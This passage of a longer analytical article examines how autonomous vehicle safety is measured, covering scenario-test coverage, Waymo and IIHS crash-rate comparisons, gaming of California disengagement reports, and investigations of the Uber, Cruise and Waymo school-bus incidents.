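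The 14 skills cover every type of collision between vehicles in the county's statistics, as well as crashes with pedestrians. In most of the remaining 37 percent, a car presumably ran off the road or hit something beside it. When Gao and colleagues tested driving models on simulated turns, most of the failures were of this kind, although such crashes by human drivers may seem the least relevant to a test of how a car deals with traffic.

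Coverage also relies on assumptions about how results carry over between cases. Liu and colleagues assume that software which passes a case will very probably pass similar ones, and that this holds for a wider range of cases around an easy test than around a hard one. From this they calculate how many cases they need for 95 percent confidence that the software has a skill. But in their worked example they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The confidence level therefore depends heavily on an assumption that they would have to test separately.

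Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for two properties that testers usually take for granted. They call an autopilot *rational* if passing a hard case means that it also passes easier ones, and *determinate* if completing a manoeuvre from one starting point means that it can also complete it from any point along the way. For example, if a car starts 60 metres from a junction and passes through safely, it should also succeed when it starts 30 metres away in exactly the same state it was in when it passed that point on the first run. Most of the eight autopilots lacked these properties, so a pass in one case was weaker evidence about similar cases than testers assume when they use coverage measures.

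In the 2025 Michigan results, Autoware failed a case that the researchers classed as low risk, in which a pedestrian stepped into the road 14.7 metres ahead. The software did not brake until it was very close, then braked weakly and hit the pedestrian. A tester who ran only the hardest cases, assuming the system would pass the easier ones, would have missed this failure.

A test set can cover most of the situations on a list and still miss most of the risk, even if every result carries over perfectly to the road. Suppose two test sets each include 90 of the 100 situations in a car's operational design domain. One leaves out ten kinds of slow manoeuvre in car parks, and the other leaves out ten kinds of encounter with pedestrians at night. Both have 90 percent coverage, but the second could omit most of the situations in which the car might kill someone. To compare how much risk each set covers,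 testers would need to know how often the car meets each situation (its operational profile) and how severe each kind of failure would be, which a checklist doesn't include.

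## Crash rates and other records from deployed fleets

Once driverless cars carry passengers every day, researchers can measure operational risk without a list of scenarios. They divide harm by miles driven, so every situation counts as often as it occurs on the road, including situations that no test designer thought of. This makes a fleet's crash record the natural check on any scenario score, but the worst outcomes are so rare that this check takes a very long time.

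### How many miles without a death

In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate was no higher. The calculation is the rule of three applied to miles instead of tests. For 95 percent confidence, a fleet with the human death rate F per mile must have only a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without a death:

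(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / F

A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove roughly 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

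Google's project became Waymo. Waymo's data page now lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is roughly the distance that looked impossible in 2016.

That leaves the question of deaths open, because the calculation assumes that nobody died and Waymo's page does not count deaths separately from serious injuries. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. The benchmark matters as much. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives more recent rates of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. A fleet would need about 222 million miles without a death to match the first rate and 575 million to match the second. Neither rate is for city streets alone, where Waymo did nearly all of this driving.

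Estimating a death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles, to measure a rate near the human one to within 20 percent. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough to compare with human drivers' rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and is the most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for its method. In its summary of the paper, Waymo reports 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury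 crashes at intersections.

The data page uses the same method for all 271.3 million miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages on that page. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
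| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so the remaining doubts concern the human crash rates. Waymo calculates these from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than motorways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, because the resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix.

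Waymo also corrects the human injury-crash rate for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. The airbag and serious-injury figures do not include this correction.

A less obvious mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Most crashes involving human drivers involve two vehicles, so American drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

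The comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars. Koopman and Widen object that a new vehicle with the latest safety equipment will beat an average twelve-year-old one even if the software adds nothing. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. But the fleet had only two injury claims in those miles (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*), too few to measure a small difference between those two groups of drivers. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for drivers who are sober and paying attention, the standard it uses in its own simulations, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

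Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Weighting test scenarios by human injury crashes would give intersections 39 percent of the weight, although they account for only 8 percent of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes would get 17 percent, although they make up almost half. Intersections should still stay in the test, since Waymo's cars may do well there because engineers worked hard on them.

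### Independent checks

IIHS repeated the comparison with its own method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. After reading the descriptions of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported 22 percent of them to the police.

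Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68 percent reduction. The same approximation as above gives an interval of 60 to 76 percent for that reduction. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

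IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and about two crashes would be expected in that distance at the overall human rate.

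On its own page, Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The study by Teoh and colleagues covers different years and different kinds of crash. It also uses human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the denser districts where its cars spend their time and where people crash more. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but it also shows how much a headline percentage can depend on a benchmark that few readers will inspect.

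IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage and Waymo is the only one that volunteers enough of it. IIHS also judged 50 crashes of Cruise cars and 10 of Zoox cars likely to be police-reportable, but without enough mileage data it could not tell whether either company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which a car turned across another's path was about a quarter to a half of the share for human drivers, and the single-vehicle share was about a fifth to a half of the human share. This agrees with the low counts at intersections on Waymo's page. A language model classified the crashes from companies' written descriptions, and it matched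 the federal data fields on crash type only 74 percent of the time. Jang's checks suggest that these errors made the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it is.

In the same preprint, Jang identifies a problem with counting injuries. In more than half of driverless crashes the car was empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless cases and 66 percent of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. This gap is in injuries per crash, not crashes per mile. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, show almost the same reduction as its injury figures.

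### Did the tests predict the record?

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't by itself show that its scenario tests were good, since the software may also handle situations the tests left out. To check the tests, a company would have to publish a predicted crash rate for a particular software version before release, preferably by crash type, and then report that version's actual crash rate on the road.

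In a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo describes its crash record as a check, after deployment, on the process it uses to approve software. But the simulation results do not predict crashes per million miles, and the record contains too few deaths or miles to test a claim about fatal crashes.

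Liu and colleagues predicted a crash rate for Autoware, but they tested the software in simulation and on a closed track, which can't provide a later record from public roads to compare with the prediction. Outsiders can't make up for this by comparing companies, as Kidd did with braking systems on the track, because they would need test scores and crash rates for several systems, and only one operator publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate.

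### Changes in what counts as a crash

The federal records come from the Standing General Order, under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, and one company reported scraping the underside of a car while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage closer to the level at which police expect human drivers to report a crash.

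The number of reports per mile could therefore fall sharply after that date without any change in the cars. IIHS judged that 78 percent of the crashes it reviewed from the earlier period would not have been reported to the police. If the new threshold had excluded exactly those crashes, 100 reports would have become 22. Meanwhile, the fleets were growing, which raises the total. Comparing raw totals from 2024 and 2026 mixes these two effects with any change in safety. Injury and airbag crashes are a better guide because companies had to report them under both versions.

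Using tows to identify severe crashes can mislead. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. The automated cars were usually the ones hit, often while standing still, so damage alone would not explain the difference. Fleet operators send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is a cracked sensor. When Jang treated every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared ten times as common among driverless cars' severe crashes as among human drivers'. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of the driverless cars' severe crashes involved reversing.

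Companies also write the crash descriptions that much of this research depends on. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang's language model, using the companies' descriptions, produced the same result in only 7 of them, so Jang relied on the contact data to determine who hit whom.

### Disengagement reports as a target

California's disengagement reports are the clearest case of a fleet record that companies had reason to manage. To test on the state's roads, a company had to report each year how often its cars *disengaged* from autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over to stay safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article from the American law firm Fenwick, describes the rule as it stood that year. No other state published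 anything similar, so journalists and investors compared companies by their disengagement figures.

Companies could describe disengagements largely as they chose. Many blamed a "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a cautious driver stepping in early to the software missing an object. Toyota's research institute used one vague phrase, about a safety driver acting proactively, for nearly all of its disengagements. Others reported "planned" disengagements, which might have been deliberate tests of a fault or a sign that the engineers knew the software wasn't ready.

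Companies could also raise their miles per disengagement by driving on easier roads. In an invented example, a company's cars disengage once per 1,000 miles in the city centre and once per 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If the company drives 50,000 miles in each, it reports 55 disengagements, or about one per 1,800 miles. If it drives 10,000 miles in the city and 90,000 in the suburbs, it reports 19, or about one per 5,300 miles. The distance between disengagements nearly triples with the same software. Fenwick notes that some companies accused competitors of doing this, though an accusation from a competitor is weak evidence that it happened.

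The measure could also discourage good engineering. A company that tested its newest and buggiest software in California, near its headquarters, would look worse than one that tested it elsewhere. Difficult routes would raise the count even when the test driver kept everyone safe. Worst of all, the easiest way to avoid a disengagement is for the driver to wait a little longer before taking over. Waymo said the measure gave no relevant insight into its technology and didn't distinguish it from its competitors.

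Crash rates are harder to manipulate, because an injured cyclist will usually have told someone outside the company. But they also depend on where and when the vehicles drive. Koopman and Widen cite figures from Pennsylvania, where the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the turnpike, the safest. A company could therefore lower its raw crash rate by adding motorway trips. Waymo's weighting by district removes much of this advantage within a city. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Driving less at night, when crash rates are higher, would still make Waymo look safer by comparison.

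A company could also leave out crashes for which the other driver was legally to blame. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that other drivers rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, with the driver behind legally at fault every time. They want operators to do better than human drivers both on crashes they cause and on all crashes combined. Waymo's page and the IIHS study count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also omit uninvolved vehicles. This keeps the comparison consistent but leaves out any collision between two other drivers who were trying to get around a stopped robotaxi.

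### Old miles and new cars

A crash record shows how the software running at the time performed on the roads where it ran. Waymo pools all its driverless miles across software releases and argues that splitting them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse. IIHS and PARTS similarly pool data on different manufacturers' braking systems.

Pooling all of a fleet's miles into one crash rate can hide a sudden deterioration. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and then a faulty update doubles the rate for the next 10 million miles. The total rises from 120 crashes to 132, but the pooled rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.63. The last 10 million miles alone contain 12 crashes instead of the expected 6, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Waymo's fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, would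 cover that distance in under three weeks. The same approach wouldn't work for serious injuries because they are too rare, occurring in Waymo's fleet about once in 90 million miles.

In Waymo's successive updates, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92 percent after about 170 million miles, 94 percent after 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and 95 percent after 271 million. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent each time. These similar results are less reassuring than three separate ones would be, because each total includes the previous one. About 63 percent of the miles in the latest total were already in the first.

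Software updates also undermine the statistics because one update can make many cars fail at once. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats every mile as an independent trial. This is nearly true of human drivers, since one driver's mistake doesn't make a thousand others repeat it, but Koopman and Widen point out that every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same driving software. A bad update, a power cut that turns off the traffic lights or an overloaded phone network could therefore cause many crashes in one day, after years with no sign of the danger in the crash record.

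In new places, too, a fleet may have driven too few miles for its crash record to show much. Waymo's page reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, one would expect about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about 15 percent of the time. In Los Angeles, where one would expect about 10, a count of zero is strong evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

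Insurers have to price this uncertainty. They usually take a weighted average, giving a city's own crash rate weight Z and the fleet-wide average weight 1 − Z. Z rises towards 1 as data from the city accumulate. For example, with an invented city rate of 8, a fleet average of 5 and Z = 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. For four Waymo cities with 116 million miles between them, Jang's pricing paper finds values of Z from 0.12 to 0.46, so the fleet average counted for more than local data in every city. The paper also presents a method meant to improve on this by borrowing most from the cities with the most similar roads, but calculates that the benefit would become detectable only with about twelve cities.

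Deployed fleets have hardly any experience of some conditions. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, and its comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few motorway miles. An operator that moves into Denver in January can't use the record from Phoenix as evidence that its cars will stop on ice.

### Who bears the remaining risk

A fleet can also improve average safety while making some people less safe. Koopman and Widen call this *risk transfer*. In their most extreme hypothetical case, road deaths fall by half, but everyone the automated cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

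They argue that a lower total is necessary but not sufficient. No identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one, should face more danger than before, and a good average should not excuse running a red light. The law already treats people this way, since saving a thousand lives does not excuse a homicide. They add that an average can lead people to credit the wrong component. If automatic braking prevents many crashes and the self-driving software causes a few, the vehicle may still be safer overall than older cars, but people would be safer with automatic braking and a human driver.

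The reply is that more people will die if a company delays a safer fleet until it has removed every uneven risk, and that these deaths matter just as much when they are spread evenly across the population. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 blog post by Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads in the previous year. After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, said that regulators should judge the technology on data from millions of miles and not on a single viral video.

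None of the groups that Waymo reports is worse off than it would be with human drivers. Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. Koopman and Widen's concern still applies to smaller groups, because Waymo's pedestrian figure is based on 7 crashes, too few to show whether children, wheelchair users or road workers are worse off. The average crash rate is good evidence for letting the fleet operate, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault near school buses unrepaired, since fixing the fault would also lower the average.

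### Monitoring the assumptions

Waiting for crashes to reveal that a test no longer represents real driving conditions is slow and harmful. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman and Widen recommend, offers a faster method through *safety performance indicators*. The standard is built around the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in that argument, with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds.

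Suppose a manufacturer's safety case assumes that its cars will encounter a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle no more than once per 1,000 miles, and will detect that pedestrian late in no more than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. Both numbers came from recorded traffic and simulation. After the fleet expands to a new city, it logs three such encounters per 1,000 miles. The first assumption has failed and this situation's contribution to total risk has tripled, although no one has been hurt yet.

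Late detections are also far more common than injuries, so the second assumption is much easier to check than a crash rate. If it holds, 100,000 encounters should produce at most 100 late detections, and 150 would be a clear warning. The same change might take years to show in a crash record. But the indicators only cover assumptions in the safety case, so if the manufacturer never considered that a pedestrian might be lying in the road, none of them will give a warning.

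## What individual incidents show about missing scenarios

After a serious incident, investigators can study video, sensor logs and design documents to find out why a car behaved as it did. This reveals far more about the causes than a crash rate does, but only for one event at a time. In the United States, a 2018 incident involving an Uber test car ended in a death, and a 2023 incident involving a Cruise robotaxi ended in a serious injury. In a third American case, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and kept doing so after a repair.

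### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 40 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

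The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to keep the car from reacting to false alarms, and this used up most of the remaining time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The car could therefore have stopped in time if it had started braking at almost any point in the first four seconds after it detected the pedestrian.

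The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

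No public document lists every test that Uber ran, but its design ignored such pedestrians, so it probably did not require its software to pass a test with one. The test would have needed real sensor data, because a simulation like the Michigan researchers', which gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, would not have reproduced the changing classifications. The testers would also have had to judge the software without the safety driver, since a driver who braked in time would have hidden the fault.

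Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which recognised a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the original impact. This check was necessary, but it covered only one encounter and did not test variations, such as a person pushing a pram across the same road.

### After the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

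Cruise commissioned two investigations and released the reports in January 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. One of the car's cameras still captured the woman's legs, but the software did not detect that a person was under the car.

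Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, analysed both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He criticises the idea that a standard manoeuvre such as pulling over will always make a car safe when something goes wrong. The software needed accurate information about the scene after the collision, including where the pedestrian was, before it moved the car again. Koopman also thinks the car should have responded to the first crash, which happened right beside it.

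Cruise had clearly considered what its cars should do after a collision, because the software chose between stopping and pulling over. It is not publicly known whether the company had ever tested that choice with a person under the car. To catch the fault, a test would have had to continue after the impact, and many tests don't. NAVSIM scores a plan zero if it causes a collision with another road user, whatever the car does next, and a tester who follows UN Regulation 157 excuses a collision that a careful driver could not have prevented. A tester who decided that the robotaxi couldn't have avoided the woman might therefore have recorded no failure.

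Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of at least one such collision, and Cruise's driverless cars had driven about 5 million.

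### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week by then, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

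Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 19 violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one case, according to a school district letter cited in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

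Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

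Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to issue a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go to a garage because they already had the fix.

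On 20 November, the Austin school district complained to Waymo about five violations since 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it. But the district told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025), and by mid-January School Transportation News put the total at 24 violations.

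On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has "received no citations since March 2026".

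Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Without the total and the dates, the word "most" is hard to interpret. Waymo's cars had the fault for only about two months before the fix, while the period after it could be much longer. In Austin, violations became less frequent, with 19 in the 12 weeks to 14 November and 5 in the next 9 weeks, although the later period included the Christmas holidays.

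Waymo's statement about citations, if complete, would be good evidence of improvement. Austin's schools have been open for roughly 20 weeks since the end of March. If violations had continued at the rate seen in the 9 weeks after the fix, there would have been about 11 in that time, so a count of zero would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, and cars can pass buses illegally where no camera is running.

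Waymo's engineers had thought about school buses, so the missing scenario, if there was one, was probably narrower than "a stopped school bus". It isn't publicly known whether Waymo tested for it before the August release. In Atlanta the car stopped, so it would have passed a test that ended at that point. To catch the fault, Waymo would have had to continue the test until the bus pulled in its stop arm, and repeat it with each new release, because the same feature had not caused this behaviour before August. Ordinary test driving might not have helped much, because if Waymo tried out the release on public roads during the summer, its cars would have encountered few school buses.

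### The worker who answered "No"

The violation on 12 January 2026 happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin met a bus picking up students on the other side of a road with no central divider. The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

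Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker who advises the company's cars. A fourth vehicle passed. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and there were no collisions.

A test of the driving software alone would not reveal this failure, because the software stopped correctly and sent a sensible question. In a simulator, the tester has to supply the answer and would naturally give the right one. To catch the problem, testers would need to show real workers the images they see on the job, under the usual time pressure, and count their mistakes. They would also need to find out what the car does after a wrong answer, and whether it checks the answer against its own sensor data on the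 flashing lights.

Even rare mistakes by workers could matter. If a car asks for help at one stopped bus in 20, and workers give the wrong answer one time in 100, the car will illegally pass one stopped bus in 2,000, even if its software makes no mistakes. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No", or the probable cause of any of the Austin incidents it is investigating.

After Waymo's cars drove into closed motorway lanes in the spring of 2026, the repairs it listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) included more scope for remote workers to assist when a car enters a construction zone. The safety of the repair therefore depends partly on those workers, so tests of it need to include them.

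### Was the repair too narrow?

Engineers who repair a fault using a list of reported cases can fit the repair too closely to those cases, just as developers can tune a system to a benchmark. The software then handles the reported encounters correctly but fails when a bus stands at a different angle or has different lights. This could explain the violations after November 2025, but so could several other causes.

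Waymo's cars may have had more than one fault. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it described, all from 25 September to 14 November, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the end of that period. Some of the other violations may have had a different cause, so the fix could have worked as intended without resolving it. The January incident, in which a worker gave a wrong answer, also doesn't fit the fault Waymo described. Alternatively, a later release may have brought back the fault that the August release created.

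The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on the Austin district's own buses in December 2025. This was reasonable, but it makes Austin a poor place to test the repair. A better test would use recorded encounters with buses in districts whose data the engineers had never seen. If the cars stopped reliably in Austin but not in those districts, the repair was probably too narrow. NHTSA says it will use its query to look for the causes of the later incidents. So far, neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has established them.

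Waymo's problems with closed motorway lanes followed a similar pattern. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all of them by 29 June.

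*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three more Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the earlier corrections had not solved the problem and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped its freeway service in every market.

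The first two groups of incidents involved different kinds of closure, marked by signs in Phoenix and cones in California, so a fix for one might have done little for the other. But construction zones vary a great deal, and any system that has difficulty with them would probably fail repeatedly, even if its engineers generalised from each case as well as they could.

### From a single event to a rate

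A case report can prove that a car met a situation it couldn't handle, and often explain how it failed. It can also confirm a suspicion that a kind of test misses some situations. Tests based on human crash records, for instance, are likely to include few scenes in which drivers misunderstand a police officer's signals. In November 2026, Waymo recalled cars over such a scene. A car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had finished updating its cars by 6 November.

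But an incident report can't establish how common a gap is. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin would be a failure rate of 1 percent if its cars had met 2,400 stopped buses there, and 0.01 percent if they had met 240,000. The number of encounters is not public. The count of failures may also be incomplete, since it depends on cameras, witnesses and what companies choose to look for in their own logs.

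These reports also don't show that optimisation produced any of the gaps. The NTSB blamed Uber's safety driver and the company's risk assessment and supervision. Exponent attributed the Cruise case to a misclassified collision. Waymo's August release comes closest to the pattern Goodhart's law describes, because engineers changed how the cars made predictions, presumably to improve something, and the cars' behaviour around school buses got worse. But we can't call this tuning to the test without knowing which measurements Waymo relied on when it decided to release the software, and whether they covered school buses.

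### Recalls and the cost of discovery

Developers can reply that no finite set of tests can cover every situation, and that they use recalls to close gaps once they know about them. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer told NPR that holding the highest safety standards means recognising when the company's cars should behave better. Cruise estimated that its fault was rare enough that a company could have tested on public roads for years without encountering it. Software recalls are also fast. Waymo took 12 days to change how more than 3,000 cars behave around school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January were not Waymo's, and a software update cannot change how their drivers behave.

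The objection is that people on the street bear the risk while the company finds out what its tests left out. The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of the Austin videos. Assistant Chief Pickford of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning." Waymo paid each of its tickets on time, and its cars kept passing buses.

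Much of the dispute was about what should happen after a fault is found but before the repair is shown to work. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. Yet when its cars entered construction zones the following spring, Waymo did restrict motorway driving until it had made changes.

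The pause that Austin wanted covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who have far more injury crashes by Waymo's figures. When asked about the buses, Waymo cited its overall crash record, which contains little information about stopped school buses because Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. A narrower restriction might have moved far fewer passengers to human drivers. School buses run on known routes at known times, so Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets while children were getting on and off.

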